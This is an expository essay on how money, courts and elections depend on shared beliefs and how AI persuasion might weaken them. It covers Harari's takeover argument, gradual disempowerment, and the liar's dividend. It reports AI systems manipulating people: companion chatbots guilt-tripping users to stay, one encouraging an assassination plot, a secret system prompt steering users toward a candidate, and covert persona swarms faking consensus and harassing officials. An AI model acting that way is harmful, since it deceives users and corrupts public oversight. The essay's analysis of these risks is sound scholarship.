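# AI Persuasion and the Institutions That Depend on Shared Narratives

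## What institutions owe to shared beliefs, and what persuasion and manipulation are

Money, banks, courts, elections and states are institutions that work only while enough people accept them and expect others to do the same. In the 2020s, computer programs that write, argue and imitate people became cheap to run, and some writers fear that these programs could weaken the beliefs that support institutions. Whether they could depends partly on how much institutions rely on belief, which philosophers and economists were debating long before the programs existed.

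The usual example is a banknote. A twenty-dollar bill is printed paper, and nothing in its physics or chemistry makes it worth more than other paper of that size. It could stop being money without the paper changing if shopkeepers stopped taking it, the government withdrew it, or so many new notes appeared that each bought almost nothing.

### Acceptance and expectation

Collective acceptance is one thing that normally keeps this from happening. In *Social Ontology*, the American philosopher John Searle (2006) imagines a community that builds a wall around its dwellings. The wall keeps people out because it is solid. Over the years it decays into a line of stones that anybody could step over, but people still treat the line as a boundary they should not cross. The stones now keep people out only because people accept that the line has a certain status. Searle writes the general rule as "X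 counts as Y in context C". For example, a piece of paper (X) counts as a twenty-dollar bill (Y) in the United States (C). An institutional fact is a fact of this sort, true only because people collectively treat it as true.

Institutional facts carry rights and duties. Whoever holds the bill may buy things and pay taxes with it, and Searle came to think that this power matters more than the paper, since most money now exists only as numbers in bank records. Institutional facts depend on everyone's attitudes together, not on any one person's opinion. So although the historian Yuval Noah Harari called money "a story, a fiction" in a 2024 interview with Bruce Edwards for the International Monetary Fund, on Searle's account a person who thinks a genuine bill is worthless is wrong.

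Searle's theory is about what institutions are, as Louis Larue points out in *John Searle's ontology of money, and its critics* (2022). Searle deliberately left out the separate question of why they last.

In *Convention* (1969), the American philosopher David Lewis describes tradesmen who care little what they take in payment. A trader who accepts something the others refuse is stuck with something useless, and if he refuses something they accept, he inconveniences his customers and himself. So each takes whatever he expects the others to take, whether gold, US notes, wampum or goats. The result is an equilibrium, in which nobody could have done better by changing only his own choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007), prisoners of war have settled on cigarettes as money in this way, with nobody in charge.

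Lewis defines a convention as a regularity in how people act when they repeatedly face the same coordination problem. Everyone conforms to it and expects the others to conform. Everyone also wants general conformity, so long as nearly all the others conform, and would have been content with a different regularity if people had settled on it instead. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) calls this arguably still the received view in philosophy.

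Whether a shopkeeper should accept a banknote depends heavily on whether she expects others to accept it. Suppose she gains 1 dollar on a sale if she can later spend the note, and loses 4 dollars' worth of goods if she cannot. Let p be her estimate of the chance that other people will take the note. Her expected gain from accepting it, in dollars, is p × 1 − (1 − p) × 4, which is positive only when p is above 0.8. At p = 0.75 she should refuse the note, even if she is certain that it is genuine and has nothing against the government that issued it.

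In 1993 the Iraqi government withdrew its older 25-dinar notes, but people in the Kurdish north, which it did not control, went on using them for ten years with no state behind them. In late 2002 and early 2003 the notes gained against the dollar as the odds of Saddam Hussein's removal rose, presumably because people thought a later government would honour them. The old notes stayed in use only because of what people expected, both from their neighbours and from a future state.

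### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

The shopkeeper's decision depends on what she thinks others will do, and their decisions depend on what they think she and everyone else will do. Philosophers therefore distinguish two kinds of shared knowledge that ordinary speech treats as one. A fact is mutual knowledge when everyone in a group knows it. It is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student has heard that the instructor will be late, but each may think that she alone has heard. When one student says it aloud, the students learn nothing new about the instructor, but the fact becomes common knowledge because each of them now knows that the others know it, and so on.

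That can be enough to change what people do, as an old puzzle shows. At a picnic, two of the diners have barbecue sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not her own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy, and that he will keep ringing a bell until anyone messy has wiped her face. Both messy diners already knew that somebody was messy. At the first ring, neither moves. Each then reasons that if the other had seen only clean faces, she would have wiped her own at once. She didn't, so she must have seen a second messy face. At the second ring, both wipe their faces. They could not have worked this out without the announcement, even though it told them nothing new about the sauce.

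An institution can fail in the same way even when its members' opinion of it hasn't changed. Suppose every trader in a town privately considers the currency sound, but a rumour spreads that the other traders have begun to refuse it. Each trader still thinks the currency is sound, but each one's p has dropped below the threshold, so they all refuse it and the rumour becomes true. Bank runs can follow this pattern. Conversely, the subjects of a hated ruler may each keep quiet because they suppose the others are loyal, until a square full of protesters shows them otherwise. So anyone who wants to weaken an institution can target what people think of it or what they think other people think of it.

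Nobody holds an endless stack of beliefs about beliefs, and critics such as Ken Binmore and Richard Moore have attacked this part of Lewis's definition. The examples above need only two or three layers.

### Force and interest

Some theories give belief a much smaller role. Thomas Hobbes, writing in the seventeenth century, held that people have reason to obey whoever can protect them, and that a promise to obey a threatening power creates a ruler as legitimate as one set up by agreement, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains. Smit, Buekens and du Plessis, whom Larue discusses, take a related modern view. They would drop "counts as" altogether and explain money, borders and traffic lights by people's incentives to act in certain ways towards them.

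Searle also points to enforcement in his dispute with Lewis's successors Francesco Guala and Frank Hindriks, who treat institutions as rules that people have an interest in following as long as others do. In *Status functions and institutional facts*, Searle (2015) replies with the example of the Homestead Act of 1862, under which a settler who lived on and farmed 160 acres for five years came to own them. Federal law created that rule and federal power imposed it, and people "cheated like crazy". He adds that his duty to keep a promise does not depend on whether other people keep theirs.

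These are good objections to the claim that equilibria explain what a right is. They are weaker objections to the claim that expectations help keep rights in force, which matters more for understanding how institutions fail. Enforcement also depends on belief. A land officer who evicts a squatter expects his colleagues to back him, the courts to uphold his decision and the government to keep paying him. If he stopped expecting these things, he might well not carry out the eviction. Force mostly changes whose beliefs matter, from those of the general public to those of a smaller group of officials and armed enforcers.

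How small that group is varies a good deal between institutions.

Money needs the widest acceptance, since almost everyone uses it daily. States support that acceptance by demanding taxes in money, and central banks support it by managing money's value. Andrew Bailey, in *Central bank independence* (2026), recounts how many countries, after the experience of the twentieth century and particularly the 1970s, gave their central banks formal legal powers while keeping them committed to a stable real value of money. A person whose wages bought groceries last week has reason to expect that they will next week. Much of the belief in money is a sensible response to such experience, and people can weigh a story that the currency is worthless against it.

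A court order depends more on force. Suppose a judge orders a company to pay a debt. In Searle's terms, the document counts as an order because people accept that judges have that power. In Lewis's terms, the company's bank freezes its account because the bank expects the police and higher courts to treat the order as binding. Hobbes would point to the bailiffs who enforce it. In all three views, the company's opinion of the judge matters little as long as clerks, bank staff and bailiffs do their jobs. An order against the government is harder to enforce, because courts command no troops and the officials who must carry out the order work for the government.

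Force helps least in upholding an election result. Larue notes that losing an election makes sense only under electoral rules. The declared count is a result because people accept those rules and the officials who apply them. Soldiers and civil servants then obey the declared winner, each expecting the others to do the same. Enforcement cannot simply replace this acceptance, because the election decides who gives the orders. If half the police believe one candidate won and half believe the other did, no neutral force is left to settle the matter. The losing side's beliefs also matter, in a way that a debtor's do not, because a large party that refuses to accept defeat is hard to police.

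### Legitimacy, and three ways to lose an institution

Social scientists use "legitimacy" to mean people's belief that a government has the right to rule. People who obey because of this belief are easier to govern than people who obey out of fear. The sociologist Max Weber traced the belief to tradition, faith in a particular leader, or trust that the rulers act under law, and he thought it produced steadier behaviour than self-interest or habit. Many philosophers use the same word for whether a government really has that right. *Critical Responsiveness* (2025) covers both why people put up with others' power over them and whether they should. The worry that people may stop obeying concerns only Weber's sense, though the two senses are connected. David Beetham objected to Weber that power is legitimate when people can justify it in terms of what they already believe, so a government that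 breaks its own declared rules may lose legitimacy even without propaganda.

Legitimacy depends in large part on shared narratives, which are accounts of how things are or should be that many people accept and expect others to accept. Examples include "The candidate with the most votes takes office" and "These notes will buy goods." When such narratives fail or come under someone else's control, the damage can take quite different forms.

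- **Collapse** means that people stop complying. Zimbabweans abandoned their own dollar for foreign currencies around 2009, after hyperinflation had destroyed its value. (No false story was needed.)
- **Capture** means that the institution survives but serves whoever directs people's beliefs. A country might hold elections on schedule and count the votes honestly, while one party decides what nearly every voter hears about the candidates.
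- **Erosion** means that the institution works worse because people cannot agree on what happened. A court might go on sitting, but with every genuine recording now open to the charge of being fake, trials take longer and juries convict fewer of the guilty.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. Capture even requires people to keep complying, the opposite of what happens in a collapse.

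### Persuasion, manipulation and two hard cases

The programs at issue are mostly language models, which produce text piece by piece, having learned from an enormous body of writing what is likely to come next. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers. This step, called post-training, shapes how the model behaves, including whether it follows instructions, what it refuses to do, and how it argues. A chatbot is a language model set up for conversation. The company that runs one normally gives it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user usually cannot see. Changing a system prompt takes minutes, far less work than post-training.

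Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication. The term covers both honest argument and less honest methods. Deception is getting someone to believe what the deceiver thinks is false. Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups proposed definitions into three families, and each has counterexamples. Defining manipulation as influence that the target doesn't notice excludes nagging and guilt trips, which people do notice. Defining it as trickery into a false belief or an unfitting emotion excludes peer pressure, and defining it as pressure excludes misdirection. *An Elusive Concept* (2025) raises the suspicion that no definition will capture manipulation. A rough working definition is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, often by hiding its aim or source.

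Whether a one-sided argument is persuasion or manipulation can depend on whether its aim is disclosed. For example, a chatbot might give a user ten true and relevant facts in favour of a higher minimum wage and none against. If it says at the start that it will argue for one side, this is ordinary persuasion, much like a barrister's speech, because the aim is open, the reasons are real, and the user knows to look elsewhere for the other side. If it says nothing and the user takes it for a neutral adviser, the same ten facts may be manipulative. The philosopher Robert Noggle says that steering someone's attention away from what matters most to a choice is manipulation, and leaving out all the contrary evidence may do that.

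In the second case, a company's system prompt tells its chatbot to favour one candidate, to mention only real facts, and to keep the instruction secret. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The instruction fits this definition, since users see the facts but not the rule that selected them. Under some trickery theories, the company must itself regard the beliefs or reasons it encourages as faulty, while under others they must actually be faulty. A company that sincerely backed the better candidate might not count as manipulative under either. Under the working definition, this is manipulation even though everything the chatbot says about the candidates is true, because the company exploits its users' trust that the answers are impartial and hides its aim.

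The company might object that every answer has to leave something out. Defenders of "nudges", small changes in how a choice is laid out, make a similar argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that passengers on a packed subway car cannot help bumping into each other, but this does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview.

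Many of these definitions require that somebody intends the influence, as the company does in the second case. But a chatbot can also lean towards a candidate because of something in its training that nobody chose or noticed. It might then shift just as many votes, and under those definitions nobody would have manipulated anyone.

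## The view that machine-made stories could take over human institutions

Yuval Noah Harari, the historian who called money a fiction, thinks AI could change institutions without force and without anyone planning it. He set out the argument in *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, a 2023 essay in The Economist. He developed it in his book *Nexus* (2024) and has repeated it in interviews since.

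Harari argues that people cooperate in large numbers because they believe the same stories. Stories consist of language, and AI is the first technology that can invent them. It can also form close bonds with people, which makes them more likely to believe it. He concludes that AI could come to direct states, markets and religions by supplying the beliefs they depend on. Some steps in this argument are much stronger than others.

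### Whether cooperation rests on stories

Harari told Edwards that chimpanzees cooperate only in small numbers, while billions of human strangers trade with one another because they trust the same stories. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about *Nexus* with the magazine editor Gardels, he said that even a brilliant physicist cannot build an atom bomb alone. She needs people to mine uranium, build reactors and grow everyone's food, and Harari thinks it takes an ideology or a myth to bring them together. They must also get the physics right, or the bomb will not explode, but he thinks order usually matters more than truth in holding a society together.

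But a uranium miner may not care about the ideology and may dig because the mine pays him. He still relies on a shared narrative, that his wages will buy things, but he can check it every time he goes shopping.

Critics have mostly attacked the word "fiction". The anthropologist C. R. Hallpike, quoted in a critical essay in New Politics, says that Harari confuses the immaterial with the fictional. A corporation is immaterial, but it is not fictional in the way Santa Claus is. The essay also points out that Harari contradicts himself. In *Homo Deus* he says that a thing is real if it can suffer, which rules out the euro, yet he counts trees and rocks as objective entities. In *Sapiens* he is more careful and says that money and laws exist "in a different way" from radioactivity. *Nexus* likewise treats them as "intersubjective" realities that people build by consensus, which is close to Searle's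 idea of an institutional fact.

The distinction matters because an author can change a fiction at will. Agatha Christie killed Hercule Poirot by writing a novel in which he died. Nobody could end the euro by writing that it had ended, because its users would still have reason to accept it from one another.

Harari's own examples show another limit, which is that a false story can collapse when it conflicts with the facts. His essay names Sam Bankman-Fried, Elizabeth Holmes and Bernie Madoff as people who were poor at creating real value but very good at telling stories. They raised billions of dollars, but Bankman-Fried's customers eventually asked for their deposits, Holmes's machines could not do the blood tests she had promised, and Madoff's investors tried to withdraw more than he had. The collapse can take decades, as it did in Madoff's case.

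Collins, in *Sapiens by Yuval Noah Harari*, makes a different objection. Harari writes that the principles in the American Declaration of Independence have no objective validity. If so, Collins argues, Harari has no grounds for preferring democracy to dictatorship. Harari's warning about AI has the same problem. If every social order is a myth and none is better than another, it is hard to say what would be wrong with one that a machine wrote. Harari could reply that suffering is real, so a myth that causes it is worse. But then he would be relying on a moral principle that he doesn't regard as a myth.

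Harari does not think people would abandon money if someone exposed it as a fiction. In an extract on Scroll.in, he compares nations and religions to football clubs. Fans know that people invented football, but they don't think about this during a match. An AI system that told everyone money was a human invention would therefore probably have very little effect.

### Whether skill with words is enough

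Harari's claims about language have become broader. He argued at Davos in January 2026 that AI would take over laws, books and religions because they are made of words, according to a summary of the talk in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*. The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) reports that in October he told a London audience that AI would take over "everything made of words".

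This view has some philosophical support. Searle holds that speech acts, such as declaring and promising, create all institutional facts. He calls this a very strong claim, as does his reviewer in The New York Review of Books.

But such words work only when the right person says them. Saying "I now pronounce you married" marries a couple only if the speaker has the authority to marry people. Similarly, bailiffs would not enforce a chatbot's judgment, even if it were better than a supreme court's. An AI system skilled with language can draft a law or a ruling, but people with authority decide whether the draft takes effect.

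There are two ways around this. A busy judge might sign whatever an AI system drafts, so that the system in effect decides the case. Or legislatures might give AI systems legal standing. At Davos, Harari compared AI systems to immigrants and asked whether countries would recognise them as legal persons, able to own property, file lawsuits and run businesses. People would have to pass such a law, but once it was in force, an AI system could own property and sue without further permission from anyone.

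### Whether it matters who writes the story

Harari says that the printing press and radio only spread ideas that humans already had, whereas AI can create new ones. His example in *Yuval Noah Harari* (Jiménez Barca, 2026) is AlphaGo, a Google program that beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016 by playing in a way that people had not thought of. He also told Edwards that AI systems might invent financial products that no human could understand, let alone regulate.

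In *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, Robinson calls what AI does a simulation of thought. This doesn't weaken Harari's point much, because people can believe a story even if its author doesn't, just as a new move in Go can win even if the program doesn't understand the game.

It is less clear that a story's authorship matters when people still have to adopt the story. There have always been plenty of authors. People have launched thousands of cryptocurrencies, each with a story about why it would be valuable, and most are now worth little or nothing. Harari himself describes how Christians made billions of portraits of Jesus over 2,000 years, although nobody knows what he looked like. It hardly mattered who painted each one. The image became powerful because churches spread it and believers adopted it.

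AI could make authorship matter more because it can refine messages through trial and error. A preacher can try one sermon a week on one congregation, while an AI system could try thousands of versions of a message in an afternoon, keep the ones people respond to, and vary those again. It might find a very effective message without anyone understanding why it works.

Social media works somewhat like this, and Harari treats it as a first taste of what AI will do. Companies set their algorithms to keep people on the site longer. Posts that stirred up hatred, fear and greed did this best, so the algorithms promoted them, though nobody had programmed them to. How much this harmed democracies is disputed. The algorithms chose which human posts to show but wrote none themselves, which suggests that choosing what people see can matter at least as much as writing it. Humans also wrote the printed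 witch-hunting tracts that Harari cites.

### Whether intimacy gives AI its power

In the 2023 essay, Harari calls intimacy the most efficient weapon in a political battle and says that AI can now mass-produce it. A chatbot doesn't need feelings for this, as long as people become attached to it. His example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who lost his job after saying publicly in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient. Harari asks what else a chatbot could lead people to do if it can lead someone to risk his job.

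Lemoine's case is weak evidence for political influence, since he acted on behalf of the chatbot, not a candidate or a cause. A British case is closer to what Harari fears. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot that he thought of as his girlfriend, and it had encouraged him. But he was psychotic at the time, and he had the idea of killing her before he started using the app.

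Studies of more typical users have found narrower influence. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (Julian De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,200 conversations in which users of popular companion apps said goodbye. In more than a third, the chatbot tried to keep them there, for example by making them feel guilty. In experiments, such replies increased chatting after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, so this influence didn't depend on a close bond. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, 2025) followed nearly 1,000 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent on it, though lonely people may use chatbots more. Both studies concern people's attachment to chatbots and the time they spend with them, and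 neither shows whether a companion can change its user's politics.

Intimate conversation with an AI companion is also a poor way to change a shared narrative. A companion might persuade a shopkeeper that her country's currency is worthless, but whether she takes banknotes depends mainly on whether she expects other people to take them. Private conversations do little to change that expectation, because nobody knows what other people's companions are telling them. A great many companions would have to promote the same view, and people would have to find out that they were doing so.

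Intimacy might work better where one person's beliefs matter a great deal. If a dictator trusted an AI adviser, it could capture the government by persuading one person. Harari told Gardels that manipulating a paranoid dictator would be "like stealing candy from a baby", because whoever controls the ruler controls the state. He points out that subordinates, not democratic revolutions, overthrew Roman emperors.

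Intimacy with AI could also erode institutions, even if AI didn't persuade anyone of a particular story. According to Robinson, Harari fears that AI will become people's whole connection with the world, so that they no longer need one another, and that they will lose the ability to trust anyone. Distrust can be self-fulfilling, since people who expect others to cheat may cheat first.

### From storytellers to bureaucrats

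Harari concludes that AI could take over institutions from within, without a robot uprising. He compares an AI system to a top American corporate lawyer, who would be weaker than any lion in the savannah but is more powerful than all the world's lions inside the legal system, because she knows how to use it. Similarly, AI systems don't need armies if people put them inside banks, companies, universities and militaries, where they can decide who gets a loan, a job or a university place, and what a soldier aims at. Harari calls these systems "AI bureaucrats" and doubts that anyone could switch them off once they are everywhere, since no country can simply shut down its hospitals, schools and army.

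I think this is the strongest part of his case, but it barely depends on stories. An AI system can reject a loan application without persuading the applicant of anything, as long as the bank acts on its decisions.

Harari's argument therefore has two parts, and either could be true without the other. AI might write most of what people read while officials still make the decisions. It might also make most of the decisions without changing what people believe.

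### How culture could drift without anyone intending it

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a slower process they call gradual disempowerment, which requires neither a malicious person nor an AI system that seeks power. They begin by observing that institutions serve people for two reasons. First, people control institutions directly by voting and by buying things or refusing to. Second, institutions depend on people to do the work, so they cannot neglect them completely. If AI does the work, both kinds of influence weaken.

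Newspapers are an example of how this might happen to culture. At first, a newspaper needs human reporters and readers. Then AI becomes a cheaper way to write articles, and papers that keep all their reporters lose money to papers that don't. Meanwhile, readers start asking AI assistants to read and summarise the news. Papers that write in a way the assistants pick up reach more people, so other papers copy them. In the end, AI both writes and reads most of the articles. Without anyone having decided it, the articles that survive are the ones that suit the assistants, which may differ from the ones readers would have chosen.

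Culture could also lose a safeguard. Ideas that ruin the people who hold them have tended to die out with those people. The Shakers, a Christian group that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have almost none today. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay that is mostly critical of the theory, accepts this point. A group whose beliefs stop its members from working will usually lose out to other groups, but not if AI does everyone's work. Harmful beliefs could then last much longer.

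Changes in culture would affect the state, because culture shapes what people want and what they will put up with. A government that relies on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did most of the fighting, that reason would weaken. Citizens could still vote for a government that looked after them, unless they had come to believe that leaving such matters to AI was normal or even right. Institutions would then be captured without anyone directing it, as courts and elections continued but gradually stopped serving people.

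Oil states offer a rough comparison, since they too can raise money without taxing their citizens much. Some treat their citizens badly, but Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil, treats its citizens well. So governments serve people for other reasons besides needing workers, although Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and its army.

### Objections to the drift

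*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that even if AI supplies most culture, people will still pay for it. Producers will have to make what people want, because people will own the companies and collect the profits even if nobody earns wages. Some people will fall for addictive or manipulative products, but they will visibly do badly, and others will copy those who are flourishing.

This depends on people being able to see the harm. Smoking became less common once its effects were clear, but that took decades. If a harmful idea spread to nearly everyone at once, there would be few flourishing people left to copy.

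The essay also argues that a few people are more likely to end up with most of the power. The leaders of large states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them that they were losing control, and there are few enough of these leaders to reach an agreement. The essay's guess is that everyone losing power while AI systems do what their owners want is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI systems that don't do what their owners want. It may make little difference to most citizens, though, whether their courts and elections serve a small elite or nobody.

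The essay also acknowledges that its own objection could fail if people don't want truthful advisers. In a market with hundreds of AI products, many people might prefer assistants that flatter them and play down bad news, and companies would compete to sell those. People who insisted on the truth would use AI more cautiously and slowly fall behind.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the theory for including only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that it describes society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas people normally organise, protest and pass laws when a technology threatens them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly argues that a slow process would give people time to understand the problem and respond. These are strong objections to the claim that the drift is inevitable, but they are weaker if the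 drift changes what people object to, or if people have to act through the same institutions that have stopped responding to them.

Jedlička adds that expecting powerful AI could itself disrupt society, much as expecting a bank to fail can make it fail. Harari's forecasts could have a small effect of this kind. El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports a conversation with the editor of The Economist in which Harari agreed with Elon Musk that money will disappear within ten years and said that AI will take control of the financial system. Anyone who believed these forecasts would have less reason to save money now.

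### What would count for or against this view

The forecast about money has a date, so people can check it in 2036. It seems inconsistent with Harari's remark in *Homo Deus*, quoted in New Politics, that "nobody can predict how the global economy will look in ten years". Even if money did disappear, that alone wouldn't show that AI had talked people out of believing in it. Harari told Edwards that people might come to pay for things with information, as Google users already do. That change could happen while everyone still trusted banknotes.

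A better sign that AI can create institutions would be a large religion, political movement or currency that an AI system started and that spread without a human leader or company behind it. If AI-written creeds and manifestos become common but people adopt only those that human organisations promote, then authorship matters less than Harari thinks.

Researchers could test the effect of intimacy more directly by randomly assigning people to a companion chatbot or an impersonal one, having both chatbots argue for the same policy, and comparing people's opinions months later. If the people with companions changed their minds no more than the others, intimacy would add nothing to ordinary persuasion.

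A takeover from within would show in how often judges and officials change or reject what AI systems draft for them. If they do so less and less while the drafts contain as many errors as before, they are handing over decisions and not just saving time. Laws that let AI systems own property or sue would be further evidence for Harari's view.

The gradual disempowerment hypothesis predicts that governments will spend less on health and education as they depend less on their citizens' work, even where voters want more spending. The hypothesis would look much less likely if voters kept winning that spending after AI had taken over most jobs, or if people who saw an AI product harming its users stopped using it and got their governments to restrict it.

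## The view that fake agreement and constant doubt are the main threat

Some researchers worry less about AI winning arguments than about AI misleading people about one another's opinions. They focus on public posts because readers take them as a sign of what other people think, so the posts can change what readers expect everybody else to do. A companion chatbot can do little to change those expectations because it talks to one person in private. These researchers also worry that once people know how easily AI can fake a recording, they will stop believing real ones.

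Fake agreement could make elections collapse if voters reject a result because they wrongly think most others reject it. It could also lead to capture if the operator of the fake voices can steer the outcome. General doubt is more likely to cause erosion.

### How a swarm could fake a majority

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, which the journal Science published in January 2026, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

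- keep lasting identities and remember what they have done;
- work towards shared goals while varying their tone and content;
- adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond;
- need very little human oversight;
- can operate on several platforms.

Older networks of fake accounts, called botnets, mostly repeat the same messages on a schedule, and platforms can catch them because so many accounts behave alike. The personas in a swarm could each have their own slang, interests and posting times. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper about the risks in Africa, distinguishes swarms from groups of AI personas that people still direct. According to the paper, the components of a swarm are already emerging, but nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use.

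Suppose a city's online forum has 200 real members, and 80 of them (40%) want the council to ignore the result of a disputed mayoral election. An operator adds 100 fake personas, uses them to chat about bus routes and restaurants for a few months, and then has them all support ignoring the result. Now 180 of the 300 apparent members (60%) are in favour, although no real member has changed her mind. Adding 41 personas would have produced a bare majority.

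Some of the 120 real opponents may then keep quiet. If 40 of them do, a reader sees 180 people in favour and 80 against, and apparent support rises to 69%. *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents* (2025) cites a 2014 Pew survey in which social media users were much more likely to voice an opinion when they believed their network agreed with them. Other members may change what they do. For example, a council clerk who thinks the public supports the council might carry out an order she would otherwise have refused.

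This false appearance of agreement is called synthetic consensus, and Schroeder and colleagues think it works because people adjust their opinions to their peers more than to evidence. Following peers can be reasonable, since 100 people who reach the same conclusion independently are probably more reliable than one person. But 100 personas run by one operator represent only one opinion. Readers who count them separately will overrate the evidence and may pass the opinion on to others who count it again.

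The paper also describes how swarms could harm institutions more directly. They could spread small doubts about electoral commissions, courts and statistics offices until people would accept postponing an election as an emergency measure. They could harass an official or a journalist with abuse that seemed to come from thousands of angry citizens, and she might quit before anyone found out that the citizens weren't real. Schroeder and colleagues present these as possibilities that depend on how platforms and governments act. Swarms could also fill the web with false text for chatbots to learn from, as the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, already seems to do.

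### What experiments on crowds and bots have found

Other people's apparent approval affects how people behave online. In 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor reported an experiment with about 100,000 comments on a news site where users vote comments up or down. They gave some randomly chosen comments a single fake upvote at the start. The next reader was 32% more likely to upvote these comments, and their final scores were 25% higher on average. Fake downvotes had no lasting effect, because other readers corrected them. The experiment measured votes, though, and a reader can upvote a comment without changing her view of its subject.

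A determined minority can also change a convention. In 2018, Damon Centola and colleagues reported an experiment in which they paid people in groups of 20 to 30 to agree on a name for a face in a photograph. Once a group had settled on a name, members secretly working for the researchers began to insist on a different one. The groups switched only when these members made up about a quarter of the total.

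This resembles Lewis's tradesmen, who take whatever they expect others to take. But the players earned money by matching whoever they met, so they had to deal with the minority of researchers' accomplices whether or not they believed them. Fake personas on a forum can't refuse cash in a shop, and people see every day that others still accept it. Fake agreement should therefore work better on rare events, such as a disputed election, where people have little recent experience of what others do.

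Experiments with AI agents have mostly used a single bot with helpful aims. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), people chose whom to follow over three rounds, and some groups included a bot that argued for accurate beliefs. In those groups, 70.2% of participants followed the bot at least once, and just over half of them did so in all three rounds. Followers tended to move closer to the truth. Participants also tended to follow other people whose views were close to the bot's, so the bot influenced whom they listened to as well as what they believed. A bot that spread falsehoods might do the same, though its case would be harder to argue.

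*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 participants, in which a bot joined group discussions. The bot widened the range of arguments people discussed, even when they knew it was an AI. A swarm of covert personas would try to do the opposite, pretending to agree so that one view seems universal. Neither experiment tested this, so they don't show how far synthetic consensus would change political opinions.

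### Whether anyone would see the fake accounts

Fake accounts can't create an appearance of agreement if nobody reads their posts. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that during Russia's operation on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that relying on human staff made that operation slow and expensive, and that AI would remove those limits.

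That is only a partial answer, because making text easier to produce doesn't create more readers. Swarms could get around this by joining communities that people already read, as in the forum example. But to reach 10 million people through forums of 200, an operator would need to join 50,000 forums, and with 100 personas in each, that comes to 5 million personas. The operator could manage with far fewer if real people or a platform's algorithm spread the posts. Without that help, a swarm could more easily distort a local dispute than a national one.

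Platforms also remove fake accounts, since people who think they are talking to bots may leave. But fake accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in revenue, and users often can't recognise them. Schroeder and colleagues therefore expect platforms to keep fake accounts to a tolerable number rather than try to eliminate them.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well platforms are detecting swarms. Nobody has found many, but a good swarm would look like a group of ordinary people, so there could be few swarms or they could be well hidden. Independent researchers would need access to the platforms' data to find out. Even finding swarms might not undo the harm. Some operators may want people to discover their personas, because users would then start to suspect that real people were fake.

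### The liar's dividend

The worry about doubt is older than ChatGPT. In *Deep Fakes*, the American law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) wrote about deepfakes, realistic AI-made recordings of people saying or doing things they never said or did. Deepfakes can deceive people directly, but their existence also helps a guilty person dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Chesney and Citron called this benefit the liar's dividend. They argued that it grows as the public learns more about deepfakes, because the denial becomes more believable. If people can no longer trust what they see and hear, they expected power to shift to whoever has the most prominent voice, which would suit authoritarian leaders.

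Such doubt has occurred in real cases. In Gabon, an allegation that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped set off a failed military coup, as Schiff, Schiff and Bueno note in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that people dismissed genuine videos of Alex Pretti confronting immigration officers days before his fatal encounter with officers in Minneapolis.

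*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as a calculation. A voter sees a recording that has passed a detector. Let g be the share of recordings that she thinks are genuine, s the share of fakes that the detector catches, and f the share of genuine recordings that it wrongly flags. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this recording is genuine is

g(1 − f) / [g(1 − f) + (1 − g)(1 − s)]

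and the liar's dividend is 1 minus this.

For example, suppose she thinks that 900 of every 1,000 recordings are genuine, and the detector catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings. Then 855 genuine recordings and 20 fakes pass, so the chance that a recording that passes is fake is 20 in 875, or about 2%. A politician who denies a genuine recording is unlikely to convince her. Now suppose that, after reading a lot about deepfakes, she thinks only 500 in 1,000 are genuine. She would then expect 475 genuine recordings and 100 fakes to pass, which puts the chance of a fake at about 17%. The denial is now much more plausible to her, although the actual number of fakes may not have changed.

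People may not reason like this, so Schiff and colleagues tested the idea in five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, the politician either said nothing or falsely claimed the story was fake. In some versions of the false claim, the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and in others the politician blamed political opponents.

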